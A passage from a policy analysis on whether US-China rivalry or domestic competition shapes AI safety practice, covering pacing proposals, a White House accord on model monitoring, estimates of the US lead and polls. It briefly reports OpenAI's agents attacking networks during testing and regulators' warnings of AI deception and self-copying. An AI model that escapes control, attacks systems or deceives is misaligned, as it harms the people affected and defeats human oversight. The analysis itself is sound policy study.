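2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

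He did not ask anyone to halt training. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have been of little use because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Now, he argued, "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

Amodei wrote that the American lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, limits how far democracies can slow down in the second step. If they slow by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps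 to pace AI development* lists his means: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

Amodei's use of the China argument is more limited than that of Sacks, who cited China as a reason to reject a safety measure altogether. Amodei accepted a slowdown but argued that competition with China should limit it.

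According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support. Altman added on 14 September that American competitive pressure should never excuse recklessness (Exame, *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança*, 2026).

### Washington's reply

President Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). He also wrote online that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies held accountable for what they built, but he too stressed staying ahead, saying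 that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

Johnson was responding to a proposal for a moratorium, which Amodei had expressly ruled out. Unlike a moratorium, pacing does not stop development. None of the three said how much development could slow before the lead was lost.

All of them had influence over federal rules and connected China directly with slowing down, so decision-makers were clearly using the China argument. It is less clear whether the argument changed anyone's mind. Trump also called fear of AI a hoax, and someone who believes that has no reason to slow down even without a rival. He had already cited the lead over China as his reason for postponing the review order in May. Concern about China is more likely to have kept Bessent from supporting a slowdown, because he had led much of the government's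 response to Mythos and plainly took the danger seriously.

The reply didn't stop the developers. OpenAI announced its broadest pause less than two weeks after Trump had rejected a slowdown.

### The Accord and the talks with Beijing

On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

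- internal monitoring of models during training and use, including for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each signatory may choose its own auditor and that the Accord sets no common test method. Its use of outside evaluators resembles the first step of Amodei's proposal. None of the Accord's four layers limits the pace of development, so Washington took up the part of his proposal that did not raise the question of China.

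On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are also members. The force's task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

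Talks with China went a little further than Trump's rhetoric suggested. After he met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Another exchange was planned by November, but no later round is known to have taken place by early December. The channel could help if one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks, but it does not commit either side to slow down.

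By December, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, though thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. The companies that signed the Accord had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

Both leading developers also called for further measures on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei also answered the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable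 precautions. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

### How much delay fits inside the lead

Estimates of the US lead over China provide a check on Amodei's limit. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the lead averages about seven months. The article adds about two months because Epoch counts from public release, and American developers often hold finished models back longer than Chinese developers do. UK AISI's July estimate of four to seven months covers only Chinese open-weight models and cyber tasks.

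The table subtracts each delay from two of these figures. It assumes the worst case for the United States, in which American progress stops entirely during the delay and Chinese developers keep their pace.

| American delay | Lead left from 4 months (UK AISI's lowest estimate) | Lead left from 7 months (Epoch AI's average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 30-day review | 3 months | 6 months |
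| Anthropic's six weeks | 2.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 90-day wait | 1 month | 4 months |
| One extra year | China ahead by 8 months | China ahead by 5 months |
| Two extra years | China ahead by 20 months | China ahead by 17 months |

Everything OpenAI, Anthropic or the White House has actually done fits easily. The real delays are probably shorter than the table suggests, because OpenAI's two-week pause covered only one kind of training and a developer can work on its next model during a 30-day review. The 90 days are the longest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose before a developer uses a new model to build its successor, and the developer could keep using its older models in the meantime.

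A one-month review that postpones only releases reduces a lead by one month in total, however many models go through it, because each model comes out a month late. But delays to development accumulate. Two full 90-day stops would use up about six months of a seven-month lead, and a third would more than exhaust it. Running at half speed for a year would also use up six months.

The "extra year or two" is longer than a seven-month lead, so it does not fit if only the United States slows down. Amodei's plan for reaching it depends on a wider lead, cooperation from Beijing, or both. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese developers. By the earlier formula, *d*(1 − *f*), one extra year fits within the seven-month lead if Chinese developers lose at least 0.42 of a month for each month of American delay, and two years fit if they lose at least 0.71.

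Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past returns on computing power, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers gain even more from being behind, since they can also buy last year's training data cheaply, read about proven techniques and sometimes steal secrets.

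If American developers stopped advancing but kept their current models on the market, Chinese developers could keep copying those models and would catch up after about seven months, with nothing left to copy. If they would have needed 13 months to reach that level with their own computing power, they might not pull ahead until then. American developers could therefore just fit in one extra year, but not two, before being overtaken, though they would have no lead for several months of that year. This calculation is rough, and a company that has copied a good model may have learned enough to improve on it sooner.

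Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a longer estimate of the lead, equating a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. It argues that AI safety rules would have too little effect to decide the race. Even Amodei's longer figure would almost fit within a two-year lead.

How developers slow down also matters. Rivals can still learn from models already on sale while developers pause training. Keeping a finished model private immediately leaves Chinese developers with less to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the lead and perhaps widen it. But a private model can still escape or attack someone during testing, as OpenAI's agents did, so release delays do little to reduce the danger that had most alarmed Amodei.

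If his measures against distillation work, the lead grows towards 13 months, but Chinese developers then depend less on American models, so an American pause slows them less. The months that distillation saves them therefore can't be counted both as extra lead and as a slowing of Chinese development during a pause.

### Whether any lead is large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

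This is a serious problem for Amodei's approach because he gives two conflicting instructions. He allows a slowdown of up to the size of the lead, but he also tells democracies to keep the lead as large as possible, and every month of slowing reduces it. A government that followed the second instruction strictly would never slow down. To apply the first, it would have to choose a smaller lead that it would accept, say three months, and slow down until the lead shrank to that size. Amodei gives no such figure in the passages that state the limit.

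Qian thinks the obstacle is partly psychological. People who accept that Chinese models are months behind still worry about China's engineers, electricity and data. She replies that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to use that power for AI. If she is right, a longer lead would not reassure these people, because their worry doesn't depend on its length. Her evidence from Washington is a set of conversations, though, and officials considering an actual proposal might be able to say how long a lead would be enough.

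In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a lead refers to, how large it is, and how long it lasts. A six-month slowdown would be shorter than CAISI's overall estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag but longer than UK AISI's estimate of its lag on short cyber tasks.

Other critics see a contradiction in asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two are compatible if export controls add months to the lead while slower development uses them up. But this approach puts widening the lead first. In May, Anthropic had argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage. If Washington adopts the controls but never judges the lead sufficient, the result will be a policy against China without a slowdown.

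The controls may also make the third step harder. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a formal model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the laggard comes to believe a catastrophe would be more damaging, rather than when its chip supply is cut. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei should therefore have said more about sharing evidence of danger with Beijing and less about chips. It also doubts that anyone could verify a limit on self-improvement, because a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions.

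### Replies from China

The Chinese government publicly refused to slow down. On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to the state-run Global Times. The newspaper also quoted Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, who said American firms were nervous about better Chinese models and wanted to hold competitors back. His prediction that "no company will actually slow down" was too confident, since OpenAI had already paused some training in August. He had more reason to suspect the American firms' motive, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay.

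Chinese officials treat the danger as real. In the 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, the country's internet regulator warned that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. The 2026 update, published two days after Amodei's essay, added that AI was increasingly capable of deception, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in Mint. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, then criticised countries that invoke national security too broadly, a veiled reference to American chip controls.

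These fears do not lead Beijing to favour a slowdown. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that Chinese companies and policymakers think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off because they have limited computing power and progress more slowly. They worry more about political content, social unrest and chatbots that people come to depend on, and Beijing's pre-release tests are aimed mainly at such dangers.

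Senior advisers repeated the refusal in more detail at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after the new essays from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said "development is paramount" and would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, wanted evidence and the market to determine the pace of development, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Faisal takes these remarks from the *South China Morning Post*.

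These replies support Amodei's assumption that China would not slow down voluntarily, but they leave open whether China could keep its pace without new American models to learn from. Gao's exception may be wider than he intended, since agents that change their own objectives are close to what worries Amodei. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it.

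Some Chinese companies are still working on AI that can improve itself. In July, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on such systems. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including by spending billions of dollars to understand how AI makes decisions.

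## China or domestic rivals as the cause

Developers clearly did less to limit harm in only one of the eight cases, which covers the late, thin and missing safety documents of 2025 and the shorter tests at OpenAI. No company blamed that decline on China. Politicians and lobbyists cited China far more often, but they were discussing laws, orders and government programmes.

| Case | Who cited China against safety | Did the argument come first? | What else explains the decision | What changed in practice |
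|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the 2023 order | David Sacks, but not Trump | No | A campaign promise; the cancellation of dozens of other Biden orders | No known cut in testing |
| Submissions after R1 | OpenAI; others less directly | OpenAI's main requests predate R1 | Business interests; a White House already opposed to regulation | Nothing known |
| Safety institutes | Neither minister | Does not apply | Domestic quarrels over bias and free speech | Tests for catastrophic risks continued |
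| Late and thin documents | No company | Does not apply | Competition among American developers; loosely worded promises | Three late cards, one missing; shorter tests at OpenAI |
| Competitor clauses | No company | Does not apply | Competitors of any nationality; lack of regulation | Weaker promises, but no known use of a clause |
| State laws | Trump and industry, but neither governor who signed a law | Yes, for Trump's order against state laws | Industry opposition; dislike of regulation | Publication became compulsory in California |
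| Pre-release review | Trump | Yes, if accounts of Sacks's call are right | Dislike of regulation; other objections to the draft | No known cut in testing |
| Calls to slow down | Trump, Mike Johnson and Scott Bessent; Dario Amodei, as a limit | Yes | Trump's view that fear of AI is a hoax | Several pauses, all for more safety |

Trump was the only decision-maker who linked China to a safety measure before acting, and he did so in three of the eight cases. Sacks also made the argument in three cases. The eight cases are less independent than they look because much of the evidence concerns one president and one adviser who also had other reasons to oppose AI regulation.

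Biden's officials worried about China at least as much as Trump's. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China". Yet Biden gave American developers new safety duties and Trump removed them. Both administrations feared China, so that fear cannot by itself explain why their rules differed.

### Rules and company decisions

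The cases suggest that people cite China to justify decisions about rules, while rivalry among American companies explains the companies' own decisions. The claim about China is fairly well supported, since no developer is known to have given Chinese competition as its reason for testing less, publishing less or relaxing a safeguard already in use.

The claim about domestic rivals has weaker support. The evidence that competition hurried OpenAI's tests comes from journalists' accounts of what unnamed testers said. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, but didn't say which competitors it meant.

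In theory, domestic competition alone would be enough to weaken safety practice. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents an economic model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, which raises the risk of disaster when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. These results don't depend on a foreign rival, but a model can't show that American companies behave this way.

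Several cases don't fit the pattern:

- Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Kathy Hochul's cuts to the RAISE Act were decisions about rules, and neither governor publicly cited China.
- At the two safety institutes, Chinese models were a reason for more testing.
- OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses of 2026 were company decisions, but competition explains them badly. Both companies slowed down while their rivals carried on.
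- Amodei used China to limit how far developers should slow down, so he applied the argument to company practice as well as to rules.
- DeepSeek R1 may have hurried the launch of OpenAI's deep research, although Google already sold a similar product.

Differences in audience may explain much of the pattern. Companies talk about China to officials who care about China, and about their promises to journalists who ask about missing system cards. A developer could privately fear competition from DeepSeek without telling a reporter.

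### After Chinese and American releases

If competition with China weakens safety practice, developers should cut back on safety more often after a major Chinese release than after a major American one. The table covers about three months after each of six releases. It counts only developers' own conduct and written policies, and it leaves out OpenAI's shorter tests because nobody outside the company knows when they began.

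| Release | Cuts, omissions or weaker promises | New or continued caution |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1**, January 2025 (Chinese) | Late cards for deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro; none for GPT-4.1; competitor clauses at Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Cards on time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No card for GPT-4.1; OpenAI's clause; a narrower security standard at Anthropic | Cards on time for o3 and Claude 4 |
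| GPT-5, August 2025 | None among the eight cases | xAI's first model card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A narrower trigger for Anthropic's promises to delay | Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public |
| **Kimi K3**, July 2026 (Chinese) | None among the eight cases | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic; stricter monitoring at OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None among the eight cases | A broader pause at OpenAI; delayed pre-training at Anthropic |

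The months after R1's release were the worst of the six periods, as the pessimists would expect. But GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's competitor clause came within three weeks of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so competition from Google could also explain them. Google DeepMind published its own clause about two weeks after R1's release, but had probably drafted it before then.

In the months after Kimi K3's release, by contrast, both leading developers paused some of their work. The attack by OpenAI's agents, which Hugging Face disclosed on the day Kimi K3 came out, is a much better explanation for the pauses than Chinese competition, so they don't show that such competition makes companies careful. By then, California's law also meant that a large developer could no longer skip a report on a new frontier model without risking a fine.

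Two Chinese shocks are far too few to test whether such shocks lead to safety cuts. Suppose half of all three-month periods contain a visible safety cut at some developer, whatever happens in China. Cuts would then follow exactly one of the two shocks half the time. Even if cuts had followed both, that would happen by chance one time in four.

The choice of periods also matters, because several overlap and none includes Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge in February 2026, the most important retreat from a written commitment. A proper test would need dozens of releases and the dates when each developer started and finished testing, but companies don't publish those dates.

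### Who spread the race narrative

Other researchers have asked who promoted the idea of a race with China, and why. In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and three co-authors released *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper that Rendall and colleagues cite on the origins of the race narrative. One of the co-authors based much of the history in Transformer on this paper. That history traces the narrative from 2017 through advertisements, testimony, lobbying, government appointments and contracts.

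AI companies' warnings about China have often accompanied requests for money or lighter rules. In 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee about Chinese military spending on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every proposal.

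This method shows who said what and how they stood to gain, but it shows less clearly that officials would have decided differently without the warnings. The history also contains evidence against its headline, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some of the people behind Biden's chip controls had worked on catastrophic risk, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks, funded two of the research groups that influenced his administration. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the magazine discloses.

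Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), examined what would have to be true for a race to end in permanent victory. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes two of his three assumptions: AI can speed up AI research, and beyond some point the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. He thought it "plausible" that AI would eventually make such a lead possible. He used the word "fiction" mainly for the belief that China is already racing the United States to AGI, which he called dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling.

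In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it. They drew on Chinese policy documents and the views of influential advisers, most of whom doubted AGI was imminent. Beijing was promoting the use of AI across the economy and showed no sign of a giant state project to build AGI.

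Amadori and colleagues' evidence is stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. They cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI his company's primary objective, and Z.ai is working on AI that can improve itself. A Chinese company could overtake American ones without a state project, so the distinction between government and companies matters less for the China argument than it may seem.

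In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri accepted national security as the goal and asked whether giving up safety rules would serve it. He considered cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term, and loss of control over AGI in the long term, and concluded that deregulation does not serve national security in any of these periods. He argued that the case for deregulation survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He also cited research on psychological biases that favour competitive strategies. But he mostly inferred motives from who benefits, and people can sincerely believe a bad argument that benefits them.

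The AI Now Institute has followed the argument the longest. Its *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023) documented the argument's use in debates on antitrust and privacy and in requests for public funding for AI. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* described how companies that had used the race to resist regulation later began using it to seek subsidies, investment and other state support as well.

However, the institute found that the race no longer helps the whole industry. Nvidia and Oracle complained about export controls that closed off foreign customers, and officials justified those controls by citing the same rivalry. The narrative has therefore hurt one of the industry's largest companies, which suggests that industry did not simply invent it for profit.

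### Replies to the critics

Many people who make the China argument clearly believe it. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" with three steps. First, AI automates AI research, so even a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader then develops weapons and defences that its rivals can't match. Finally, it can disable their armed forces cheaply, even if they have nuclear weapons. For someone who accepts all this, delaying a release by a month for testing could mean losing far more than that month's sales.

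The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control its own superintelligence. Developers need testing and research to find out whether they can, which makes the doctrine a weaker argument against safety practice. It better supports dropping a rule that has little to do with control than skipping tests of control.

Chinese progress is also real. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin criticises Washington's strategy but accepts that both the competition and the concerns behind that strategy are real. British and American government testers put the best Chinese models only months behind. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, the security company Recorded Future expects the spread of AI through each economy to matter more than who invents the best model, and finds it unclear which country is ahead in spreading it. If the company is right, a short delay to one frontier model does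 the United States less harm, but rules that discourage businesses from using AI could do more.

A self-interested argument can still be sound. OpenAI would benefit from weakening state laws whether or not those laws help China, so the benefit is not evidence either way. Self-interest matters most when a claim depends on the speaker's word, so Lehane's opinion alone deserves little weight. Anyone can check the gap between American and Chinese models against public tests, but only OpenAI knows how many weeks a testing requirement would add to a launch.

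### Safety and speed in opinion polls

According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 American respondents rated the importance of U.S. leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and the same share rated their concern about China taking the lead in that range. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House about the AI race. But in these questions, RAND didn't ask respondents to choose between leadership and safety.

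In two surveys that asked people to choose between safety and speed, most chose safety. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness, found that 80 percent of respondents would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. In a Fox News poll that mentioned China in the question, about eight in ten voters still wanted careful development, and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025).

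The most direct test is an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. An earlier poll by the same firm found majority support for protecting the American lead, so most voters want both safety and the lead, but choose safety when they have to give one up.

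America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, found that the threat of China leading in AI can still soften public support for restrictions, although rapid development remained a minority position. In its poll, a plurality thought the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home.

Public opinion in the autumn of 2026 was similar. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most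 Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

These answers are limited evidence because "careful" sounds better than "rapid", and respondents don't have to say how many months of lead they would give up or for which safeguard. Many people also misjudge which country is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, whereas government testers found that the United States was ahead.

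Still, the polls make it unlikely that politicians who use the China argument are simply following voters. Blocking state AI laws is especially unpopular. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, only 16 percent of likely voters, and 20 percent of the Republicans among them, would bar states from regulating AI. Officials' own convictions and the influence of companies and donors are better explanations for the repeated attempts to block those laws.

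### How the two causes reinforce each other

Competition with domestic rivals may lead a company to want fewer legal duties, but it is a poor argument against imposing them. A law that binds OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike leaves their relative positions much the same, apart from differences in compliance costs. OpenAI can hardly tell Congress that a testing law would help Google win if Google has to run the same tests. DeepSeek is a much better example for OpenAI to use because it is largely outside the law's reach. A company's lobbyists could therefore talk mainly about China even if its engineers were more worried about Google.

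The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes how the race narrative recasts competition for profit between private firms as competition between countries with rival economic systems. Mark Zuckerberg used that language in August 2026 when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He could not have asked the government so openly to slow down a domestic rival such as OpenAI.

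If the argument about competition with China leads to the removal of a safety rule, domestic competition becomes more dangerous. Suppose a law requires every American developer to test new models for four weeks. No company can gain on its domestic rivals by testing for less time. Without the law, one company cuts its tests to a week and launches three weeks earlier, and the others follow. The companies end up in the same order as before, with less testing. Domestic rivalry caused the cuts, although competition with DeepSeek was the reason given for removing the law.

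State support can strengthen the loop. AI Now describes how the race narrative helps companies get public money and political protection. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The race rhetoric may also weaken safety in China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. If Chinese developers become less careful as a result, American fears of an unsafe Chinese model become better founded.

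In March 2025, OpenAI cited China when it asked for protection from state rules. A month later, its testers complained of a rush to keep up with mostly American rivals. The request did not enable that rush, because Congress never granted the protection and no state rule OpenAI was fighting would have forced it to test for longer that April.

A California law has since removed one incentive to cut safety work, because AI developers can no longer gain an easy advantage by skipping a report. But the law sets no minimum time for testing, so a company can still gain a few weeks on its American rivals by testing less.
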